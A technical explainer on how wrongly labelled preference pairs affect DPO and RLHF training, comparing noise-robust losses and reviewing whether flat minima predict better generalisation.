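# Loss landscape sharpness and the sensitivity of preference training to wrong labels

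## Preference training, wrong labels and the loss landscape

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and fine-tuning on example answers. The judgements come from people or other models, and some are wrong. A separate line of research studies how the loss, the number that training reduces, changes with the model's parameters. Researchers call a solution flat if the loss stays low when the parameters shift a little, and sharp if the loss climbs steeply. A practical question is whether wrong preference judgements harm a model less when it settles in a flat region.

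### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred (or chosen) and the other dispreferred (or rejected). Developers like this format because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. However, the label records which response was preferred but usually not how close the choice was.

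To turn such verdicts into something a computer can fit, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every response a hidden score r, the reward, and makes the probability of a win depend on the gap between two scores:

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal rewards, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

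Developers can train a language model on labelled pairs in two ways. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Developers train the reward model to maximise the probability of the recorded labels under Bradley-Terry. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, the reference model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

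The newer route drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the reinforcement-learning problem. If π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible model π gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, and developers can train on the labelled pairs directly. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, its loss is

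loss = −log σ(m)

m = β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ]

The quantity m, called the margin, is positive when training has raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. With β = 0.5, a margin of 2 means that these odds are e⁴, or about 55, times what they were in the reference model. The margin measures only this change. If the reference model gave the rejected response a thousand times the probability of the chosen one, a model with a margin of 2 still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

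At the start of training the two models are identical, so m = 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whether its label is right or wrong. Once m moves away from 0, the label affects the loss, because reversing it swaps the two responses in the formula and changes the sign of m. If the model orders a pair correctly with a margin of 2, the loss is log(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.127 under the right label and log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.127 under the wrong one, almost seventeen times as much.

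### Where wrong labels come from

A label is wrong when it reverses the true order of the pair, and the flip rate is the share of pairs with wrong labels. To study wrong labels, experimenters choose a standard for the true order. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model for each of their tasks, treated its rankings as correct, and corrupted them at known rates. Another option is to treat the labels in an existing data set as correct and reverse some of them. Outside such experiments the true order is unknown, and estimates of the real flip rate depend heavily on what one counts as an error.

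Some wrong labels are simple mistakes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list tired annotators, inattentive crowd workers and workers without the needed expertise as causes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds annotators whose standards drift over time and fluent wrong answers that annotators prefer because they sound confident.

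Much of what looks like error, however, is disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two data sets that had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, they diverged on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair, they diverged on 24%. These figures exclude pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length and level of detail contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses contributed in only 14% and 24%. The 39% should therefore not be read as a flip rate. Disagreement also persists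 among carefully recruited annotators. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, the researchers kept only 16 of 50 candidates after a qualification test, and agreement among those 16 still ranged from about 60% to 74% depending on the type of task.

Developers also use language models as judges, which is cheaper but introduces other errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or agreement with the user. They then compared the verdicts of reward models and language-model judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators. The automatic verdicts differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The language-model judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues designed the answer pairs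 to expose biases, so disagreement is probably less frequent on ordinary pairs. For comparison, in earlier studies collected by Gao and colleagues, error rates on one benchmark ranged from 19 to 37% for crowd workers and from 15 to 34% for the automatic judges of the time.

Software estimates of wrong labels need the most caution. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public data sets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. A more modest reading is that many of the flagged labels were hard to predict, which doesn't make them wrong. If every flagged label were wrong, the labels in SHP would be barely more accurate than coin tosses.

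### Random, close-call and systematic flips

In a noisy data set, the flip rate matters, but so does which labels are wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) formally defines two kinds of noise. One is random flips, in which every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, however obvious the right answer is. This is a reasonable model of accidental misclicks.

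Under the other definition, errors concentrate on close pairs. A label is correct with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true gap in reward and ω sets how unreliable the annotators are. With ω = 1, about 5% of labels are wrong for pairs with a gap of 3, and 45% for pairs with a gap of 0.2. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes this kind of noise as more realistic than uniform flips, which fits the evidence that people disagree most where the choice is ambiguous. At ω = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so training based on Bradley-Terry already allows for these reversals, and how often they occur indicates how large the gap is. Uniform flips fit the model less well because they give a pair with one clearly worse answer the same error rate as a near-tie.

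For both random flips (with ε below one half) and close-call flips, however, a majority vote over hundreds of independent labels for the same pair would give the correct order. Real data sets have at most a handful of labels per pair, so any averaging has to happen across similar pairs during training.

Systematic flips differ from random ones because the errors point the same way. Independent errors centred on the right answer average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains however many labels are aggregated, even if every annotator works alone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this distinction while arguing that stress might shift annotators' judgements. The paper offers no data on that hypothesis, but the statistical point does not depend on it.

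The best-documented example is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often labels favored the longer response in three data sets. They did so for 55.7% of human labels on long-form questions, 59.6% of labels derived from upvotes on a technical forum, and 63.1% of labels in a synthetic dialogue set. Part of the excess over 50% is legitimate, because a longer answer often contains more. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar tilt for formatting. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none.

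Replacing human annotators with language-model judges can change the direction of length bias as well as its size. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the two groups differ in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured judges' preference for padded answers and found it clearly positive in three judges (+0.24 to +0.44) and slightly negative in a Claude model (−0.12).

Randomly flipped labels contradict a pattern that most of the other pairs support, so a training method that relied more on that pattern could in principle discount them. A length bias creates its own pattern, "longer is better", which a model can learn as easily as any other in the data. Results obtained with random flips are therefore weak evidence about the effects of systematic ones.

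### The loss as a surface

Averaging the DPO loss over all pairs in the data set gives one number for each setting of the model's parameters. One can picture the parameters as positions on a map and the loss as the height of the ground, although a language model's map has billions of dimensions instead of two. Training moves the parameters downhill. The shape of the ground depends on the labels, so reversing one of N labels changes one of the N terms in the average and alters the shape slightly.

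The basic vocabulary needs only a single parameter θ and a bowl-shaped loss:

L(θ) = ½ h (θ − a)²

The lowest point is at θ = a. The gradient is the slope, h(θ − a), and ordinary training repeatedly moves θ a small step against it. The Hessian is the second derivative, which here is h. It measures curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Moving θ a distance ρ away from the minimum raises the loss by ½hρ². For ρ = 0.1, the rise is 0.005 if h = 1 and 0.5 if h = 100. Sharpness is this rise, so the bowl with h = 1 is flat and the one with h = 100 is sharp, though both have the same lowest value.

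With many parameters, the gradient is a vector and the Hessian is a matrix. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. Near a minimum, the most damaging step of length ρ raises the loss by about ½λρ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue. A step of the same length in a random direction raises it on average by ½ρ² times the mean eigenvalue, which is the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues) divided by the number of parameters. Both the largest eigenvalue and the trace therefore serve as measures of sharpness, but they can disagree. Suppose one minimum has curvatures 10, 0, 0 and 0 and another has 4, 4, 4 and 4. The first is sharper by largest eigenvalue (10 against 4), but the second is sharper by trace (16 against 10). Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that tries to lower the worst loss within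 a radius ρ of the current parameters.

The last term, generalisation, is how well a model does on data it did not train on. Im and Li measure it as the share of new pairs on which the margin is zero or negative, so lower is better. A model that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, has a very low training loss, and only new pairs with correct labels can show how much fitting the errors hurt its generalisation. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, write that flatter minima "often correlate with improved generalization", which does not establish that flatness causes the improvement.

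Does a flatter solution depend less on which labels happen to be wrong? Suppose two teams train the same model on the same 10,000 pairs, and each team's copy has 2,000 wrong labels, but a different 2,000. How much will the two models disagree on new pairs, and will they disagree less if both have settled in flat regions?

Sharpness describes how a fixed loss changes when the parameters move, whereas a wrong label changes the loss itself. To link sharpness to wrong-label sensitivity, one needs an argument about how far the altered loss moves the parameters and how that movement changes the model's answers. An experiment in which a sharpness-aware method beats ordinary training on noisy labels may show that the method lowers sharpness and improves results without showing that the lower sharpness caused the improvement.

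## What wrong preference labels do to training

Wrong labels bias the solution that DPO would reach even with unlimited data. Real data are limited, so the model can also memorise individual wrong labels. The two effects need separate treatment because some changes to the loss reduce one and worsen the other.

### Bias with unlimited data

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and random flips then reverse a share ε of the labels. A label can favour A because the annotator preferred A and no flip occurred, or because the annotator preferred B and a flip did occur. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

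p̃ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p(1 − 2ε) + ε

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, p̃ is 0.74. Given unlimited labels, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = p̃, which gives a margin of m = log(p̃ / (1 − p̃)). This margin falls from 2.20 on clean labels to 1.05 on noisy ones. With β = 0.5, the best model for the clean labels would multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by 81, while the best model for the noisy labels would multiply them by about 8.

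If labels are flipped with probability ε below one half, the order of each pair stays the same, but its margin (the log-odds of the preference) shrinks. Clear-cut pairs lose the largest share. At ε = 0.2, a near-tie keeps about 60% of its margin, while a pair with p = 0.99 drops from 4.60 to 1.35 and keeps 29%. No margin can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here. A model that could set every margin independently would still rank every pair correctly. But a language model computes all its margins from the same parameters, so uneven shrinkage can change the compromises it makes between pairs. Collecting more labels of the same quality does not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the distorted preference probability.

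### Memorisation with limited data

Most pairs in a real data set have a single label. The observed share in favour of A is then 1 or 0, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as its margin grows. In ordinary gradient descent, one pair changes the parameters in proportion to

σ(−m) × ∇m

Here ∇m is the direction in parameter space that raises the pair's margin fastest, and σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.119 at a margin of +2 and 0.881 at −2, so a pair at −2 gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a pair at +2.

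A wrong label on a pair that the model orders correctly produces a negative margin. If a model orders 100 pairs correctly, each with a strength of 2, but 20 of them have wrong labels, the 80 right labels have a combined weight of 9.5 and the 20 wrong labels have a combined weight of 17.6, nearly two-thirds of the total.

The effect of this pull depends on how much the directions ∇m overlap. If every pair moved the parameters in the same direction, right and wrong labels would oppose each other and training would stop at a margin of 1.39, the ceiling from the previous calculation. But a large model can also change in ways that affect one pair and hardly any others. The right labels then do little to oppose a wrong one, and the model memorises the error as the mislabelled pair's margin rises from −2 to above zero.

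Models usually take time to memorise wrong labels, because the gradients from right labels tend to point in shared directions and add up, while those from scattered wrong labels partly cancel. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, summarises earlier findings that networks learn the clean patterns first and memorise noisy labels later. In DPO, memorisation is also delayed because every margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5, and wrongly labelled pairs gain extra weight only as the model learns. Stopping early can therefore limit memorisation, although it does not correct the bias in the labels.

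### How much performance falls

Gao and colleagues made an early systematic measurement by training T5-Large (770 million parameters) with DPO on summarisation and dialogue. They raised the flip rate in steps from 5% to 50% and measured the trained model's win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by the reward model that had defined the correct labels. Below a 30% flip rate, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Preference training still helped at a 45% flip rate, where the win rate was above one half, and did harm only at 50%.

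Later papers often quote only the steep part of this curve. *ROPO* (2024) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) both cite a 30% loss for a 10% rise in noise without giving the range where it applies.

The steepening fits the theory in *Provably Robust DPO*, where Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analysed a corrected loss for a simplified class of models. They found that random flips at rate ε multiply the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)². The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. With a fixed number of pairs, each equal increase in the flip rate towards 50% removes a larger share of the remaining information.

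Gao and colleagues also tried ordinary regularisation. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model generally did not help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) clearly made results worse. Filtering out low-confidence pairs helped for some kinds of noise. They found no significant difference between random flips, close-call flips and flips from a reward model with independent Gaussian errors. But none of these three kinds of noise was systematic, so the result cannot show that only the flip rate matters.

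Im and Li showed that the data matter too. They proved that if

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N) )

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model misorders is at most c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))). N is the number of training pairs, d the number of features, c a constant, and γ measures how tightly the features cluster. Within the permitted range, the bound on the error does not depend on the flip rate. The O(...) term hides a constant, so the theorem gives no numerical flip rate that a particular data set can tolerate.

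The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The model's final-layer features must form two sufficiently separated clusters on a sphere, one for each correct answer, and each answer must be a single token. Training must also stop while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value, so the guarantee does not cover late training, when memorisation would be worst. Im and Li checked the geometry on Llama-3.1-8B. The lengths of its feature vectors varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to the cluster centre was 0.96.

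They then fine-tuned all the parameters of that model on two sets of statements about AI behaviour. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the cluster centres were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up until the flip rate was fairly high. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the centres were 5.1 apart, and accuracy began to decline steadily at a much lower flip rate. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets better and tolerated more flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both counts. The same flip rate can therefore do more harm with some combinations of model and data than with others.

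In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs with three random seeds. A reward model compared its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels. The DPO win rate was 50.0% without added flips, 45.9% at a 10% flip rate, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%, with the steepest drop between 20% and 30%.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

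The simplest corrections assume random flips at a known rate. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m). Conservative DPO, or cDPO, applies label smoothing by mixing the loss on the recorded label with the loss on its reverse. Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

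For the logistic loss, ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Substituting this gives a simpler comparison:

cDPO loss = ℓ(m) + εm

rDPO loss = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

The cDPO and rDPO corrections start from the same noise model, but cDPO adds a penalty on large margins while rDPO adds an incentive for them.

The penalty in cDPO addresses memorisation. The gradient weight, σ(−m) − ε, reaches zero at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), so fitting a single label no longer requires an infinite margin. But the penalty makes the bias worse. Flips have already pulled the labels towards 50–50, and smoothing does so again by the same factor. For the pair with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the ideal margin drops from 1.05 to 0.59.

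The rDPO loss removes the bias but increases the variance. Its average over a possible flip is (1 − ε) times its value on the true label plus ε times its value on the reversed one. The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(m), the loss on the clean label, so the ideal margin returns to 2.20. Flips give the ordinary loss on a pair a variance of ε(1 − ε)m². The rDPO loss divides by 1 − 2ε, which multiplies that variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 2.8 at a 20% flip rate and 25 at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the resulting error in the parameters by a multiple of (1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(k/n), for k parameters and n pairs, under assumptions that include bounded parameters and a log-linear model.

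That boundedness matters because rDPO does not prevent memorisation. As the margin on a single pair grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while −εm/(1 − 2ε) falls without limit, whether the label is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO on a flipped pair, and they rely on the majority of right labels to outweigh this.

In experiments, removing the bias (rDPO) has mostly worked better than smoothing the labels (cDPO). Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, and DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. They had first dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, which made the true order easier to recover. In the comparison by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, rDPO averaged a 45.3% win rate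 over the three noisy settings, DPO 40.7% and cDPO 36.8%. Both corrections used the true flip rate, but rDPO still recovered only about half of the performance lost to wrong labels.

In practice ε is unknown, and guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low. With an assumed rate ε′, rDPO's target preference probability is (p̃ − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′). In the running example p̃ is 0.74. If ε′ is 0.1, the target is 0.8, which still understates the true 0.9. If ε′ is 0.3, the target is 1.1, which is impossible for a probability, so the margin grows without limit. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu measured the effect of an unneeded correction in simulations with a linear model. With no flipped labels, the relative error of the estimated parameters was 0.162 for a fit on the true labels and 0.445 for rDPO.

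Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. With random flips, this can work even on noisy validation labels. A model with true accuracy a has an expected score of a(1 − 2ε) + ε, so the more accurate model still has the higher expected score. This does not hold for systematic flips, because a model that shares the annotators' bias scores better than one without it.

### Losses that tolerate random flips

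Some losses need no estimate of ε. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant C for every margin. Under random flips, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εC

The added constant does not depend on the model, and the factor 1 − 2ε is positive when ε is below one half. With unlimited data, the model that minimises the clean loss therefore also minimises the noisy one. DPO's logistic loss lacks this property because its values under the correct and flipped labels do not add up to a constant. Their sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 2.25 at a margin of 2.

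*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines gradient bias as the average gradient on noisy labels minus the average on clean ones. Its formula implies that, for a symmetric loss and random flips, the noisy gradient is 1 − 2ε times the clean gradient, so it is smaller but points in the same direction. For DPO, the bias is ε times the average of ∇m, which generally points in a different direction from the clean gradient.

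The simplest symmetric loss is linear, ℓ(m) = −m. Its slope is the same everywhere, so a pair with a margin of −2 gets the same weight as one at +2. With 20% random flips, wrong labels keep 20% of the total weight throughout training, whereas they reached 65% in the earlier DPO example. But a linear loss has no minimum, so the margins grow without bound unless early stopping, a penalty or a limit on the parameters prevents it. A bounded alternative is σ(−m), the absolute error between the label and the predicted probability. Its slope is steepest for pairs with margins near zero and shrinks for pairs with large margins of either sign.

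A symmetric loss discards information about how strongly annotators prefer one response. If they prefer A with probability p, the expected loss is (2p − 1)ℓ(m) plus a constant. For any p above one half, this is minimised by making ℓ(m) as low as possible, so a pair with p = 0.6 has the same extreme ideal margin as one with p = 0.9. The ordinary DPO loss would distinguish them, at least with enough labels. A flexible model can also still memorise a wrong label under a symmetric loss when no other pair opposes it. The linear loss only stops wrong labels from gaining more and more weight relative to correct ones.

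Dr. DPO belongs here as well, although its inventors describe it differently. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, derived it from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains a model against the least favourable reweighting of its data. Their loss is

−β′ log( average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

and it multiplies the usual gradient weight of each pair by a factor proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′). Pairs that the model already orders as labelled gain weight, and pairs that contradict it lose weight. That is the opposite of a worst case. The formula takes the reweighting that makes the labels most likely, where a true worst-case method would favour the pairs with the highest loss, which are often the mislabelled ones.

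At the default setting, β′ = 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the average of σ(m). Minimising it over the whole data set is the same as minimising the average of σ(−m), the bounded symmetric loss just described. Symmetry therefore explains Dr. DPO's tolerance of random flips without the worst-case argument. Smaller values of β′ also give pairs whose labels agree with the model more influence than pairs whose labels contradict it.

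The table compares the losses at a 20% flip rate. The gradient weights are for single pairs, and the last column gives the ideal margin with unlimited data when p = 0.9.

| Loss | Weight at m = −2 | Weight at m = +2 | Ideal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.45 | 2.20 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | no finite value |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 (up to a common factor) | 0.10 | 0.10 | no finite value |

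Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogue data. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%, accuracy on test pairs fell from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO, from 64.4% to 57.1% for rDPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr. DPO. These figures probably understate the damage, because the test labels contain errors too. Im and Li estimate that 25 to 30% of the labels in this data set are wrong. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would score 75%, and DPO's accuracy on correct labels would have fallen from about 77% to 60%.

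The win rates from the same study are harder to interpret. When GPT-4 compared Dr. DPO's responses with the data set's chosen responses, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% without added flips to 61.7% at a 40% flip rate. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the model by five points, so the rise suggests considerable variation between runs or in the judging.

Dr. DPO also depends on the model being right more often than the labels it down-weights. A correct label on a pair that is difficult for the model loses weight just as a wrong label does. If the model has already learned from biased labels that longer answers are better, correct labels favouring a shorter answer lose influence, while wrong labels favouring a longer one keep theirs. *DPO-PRO*, a related method, is designed to be robust only to uncertainty about the preference probabilities, which amounts to penalising confident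 predictions where the preference signal is weak.

### When the flip rate differs between pairs

Xu and colleagues replace the single ε with a separate flip probability ε(z) for each pair z and use the likelihood of the recorded label:

loss = −log[ (1 − ε(z)) σ(m) + ε(z) σ(−m) ]

When ε(z) = 0, the loss is the same as DPO's. At one half the pair has no influence, and above one half training favours the response labelled dispreferred. Xu and colleagues estimate ε(z) by logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is under the language model, and the model's implicit rewards. They alternate between training the regression and training the language model.

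True preferences and flips both affect the labels, and the labels alone cannot separate them. A pair whose labels split 60–40 may be a near-tie with accurate labels, or a clear-cut choice with many flips. Xu and colleagues need further assumptions to tell these cases apart, and the ones they chose leave out the best-documented systematic error, which is annotators mistakenly favouring longer answers. They estimate the flip probability from features that stay the same when the two responses swap places, including the average length and the absolute difference in length. The estimate is therefore the same whether the label favours the longer or the shorter answer, so it cannot represent this error.

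Even a perfect model of the true preferences could not identify every flipped label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu calculated the limit for a single label that has a 50% chance of being flipped. If the true margin is d, the best possible test has a 1/(1 + e^|d|) probability of misjudging whether the label was flipped, which is 50% for a tie and 12% at a margin of 2. Finding every flip among n pairs requires margins of about log n, or roughly 10 for a data set of 20,000.

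Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu also simulated label flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the true and estimated directions of preference in parameter space. A fit on the true labels had an angle error of 0.153, compared with 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO. rDPO's unbiased correction had reduced the overall error by stretching the compressed margins, but it did not correct the direction. Their own RW-DPO did best in the comparison and still had an error of 0.566. Im and Li remark that their guarantee should carry over to pairs with different flip rates if the average rate is used. These simulations cast doubt on that when the rate depends on the features.

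RW-DPO gives every pair a reliability weight. Pairs whose labels agree with the model keep a weight of 1, and pairs that strongly contradict it get a lower weight or count in reverse. Like Dr. DPO, it needs a starting model that is mostly right, and its consistency guarantee assumes an initial fit that points in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues weight individual tokens, since a response with a wrong label may still contain correct statements. In their analysis, the ideal weight falls as the flip probability and the size of the token's gradient rise. Both are impractical to obtain, so PORT uses the relative ranks of token probabilities instead.

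On the language model, RW-DPO averaged a win rate of 54.1% over flip rates of 10 to 30%, compared with 40.7% for DPO. PLC-DPO, which mixes the losses for the recorded and the reversed label according to each pair's margin, averaged 54.0%. Because Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu had injected the flips themselves, they could measure how much of each method's correction was applied to flipped pairs. At a 30% flip rate, the share was 51% for RW-DPO. For PLC-DPO it was 30%, no better than chance, yet its win rate was about the same. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, with win rates of 52.8% for RW-DPO and 53.8% for PLC-DPO. They may have corrected errors already present in the data or improved training in some way unrelated to wrong labels. A higher win rate on noisy data is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the wrong labels or reduced their influence.

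## Does a flat minimum predict good generalisation?

The hope that flat solutions are harmed less by wrong labels is based partly on an older, broader claim that flat solutions generalise better. Researchers have debated this claim since the 1990s, mostly using image classifiers and clean labels. Early evidence supported it, but later tests on larger models mostly did not.

### Why flatness might help

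The idea goes back to "Flat Minima", a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), the 1997 paper defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. The argument for preferring such regions is that one can round the parameters coarsely without raising the loss much, so the model takes fewer bits to describe. A model with a short description has little room to store the accidents of its training data, so it should overfit less.

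For a one-parameter loss ½h(θ − a)², the rounding error that raises the loss by a fixed amount above its minimum is proportional to 1/√h. The parameter therefore needs a grid ten times finer when h = 100 than when h = 1, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra bits.

Interest grew when Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared networks trained with different batch sizes (the number of examples averaged over in each update). Networks trained with large batches did worse on new data, by as much as 5%, and reached much sharper minima. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small neighbourhood of the minimum. They explained that small batches give noisy gradients, which move training out of sharp minima, while large batches give more precise gradients, so training stays in whichever minimum it reaches.

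But a larger batch also means fewer updates for the same number of passes through the data. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the gap to the number of updates and closed it by training for longer. The survey also reports training on ImageNet, a large image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy after adjusting the learning rate. Large batches therefore don't have to generalise worse. The longer runs may also have found flatter minima, so this evidence weakens the batch-size argument without refuting the flatness explanation.

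### The PAC-Bayes argument

PAC-Bayes, a family of theorems in statistical learning theory, gives flatness a formal role. One starts by choosing a probability distribution P over the parameters before seeing any training data. This is the prior. Training then produces parameters w. Instead of using w itself, one draws parameters at random from a second distribution, Q, centred on w, which amounts to adding noise to the trained model. For an error between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, the following inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

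average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

The square root is the complexity term. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, and P is centred on w₀, it has a simple form:

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

Flatness matters because of σ. More noise shrinks the complexity term but tends to raise the training error of the noisy model. In a flat region the training error stays low under more noise, so one can use a larger σ. Suppose that w ends up 10 units from w₀, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If the model tolerates noise of σ = 0.1, the complexity term is about 0.50. If it tolerates σ = 0.2, the term is about 0.25. (Choosing σ after training adds a small correction.)

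This is an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that sharp solutions generalise badly. At σ = 0.01 the complexity term in the example is about 5, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, noted that almost all existing bounds were equally uninformative for networks used in practice, although Dziugaite and Roy had obtained a meaningful one in 2017 by optimising Q. The inequality bounds the average error of the noisy models, not the error of the trained model itself. Its complexity term also depends on distance from w₀, so a flat solution far from w₀ can have a worse bound than a sharper one nearby.

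The theorem also assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data, wrong labels included. In preference training, a model can therefore have a low bound and still have learned systematically flipped labels.

### The first large test

Jiang and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts generalisation. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), giving each three values, and trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Repeat runs and a second data set brought the total above 10,000 networks. They trained each network until its loss was about 0.01, so that differences in how well it fitted the training data couldn't explain much. They compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training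 error.

They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it gets every pair backwards. Measures based on sharpness did best overall. A bound built on worst-case sharpness scored 0.400. A simpler measure, which scaled each perturbation to the size of the parameter, scored 0.484, meaning that it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. PAC-Bayes measures, which use random noise instead of the worst case, scored 0.293 without scaling and 0.365 with it. The VC dimension, a classical measure of model complexity, scored −0.251, so it was a poor predictor even though it also appears in valid generalisation bounds.

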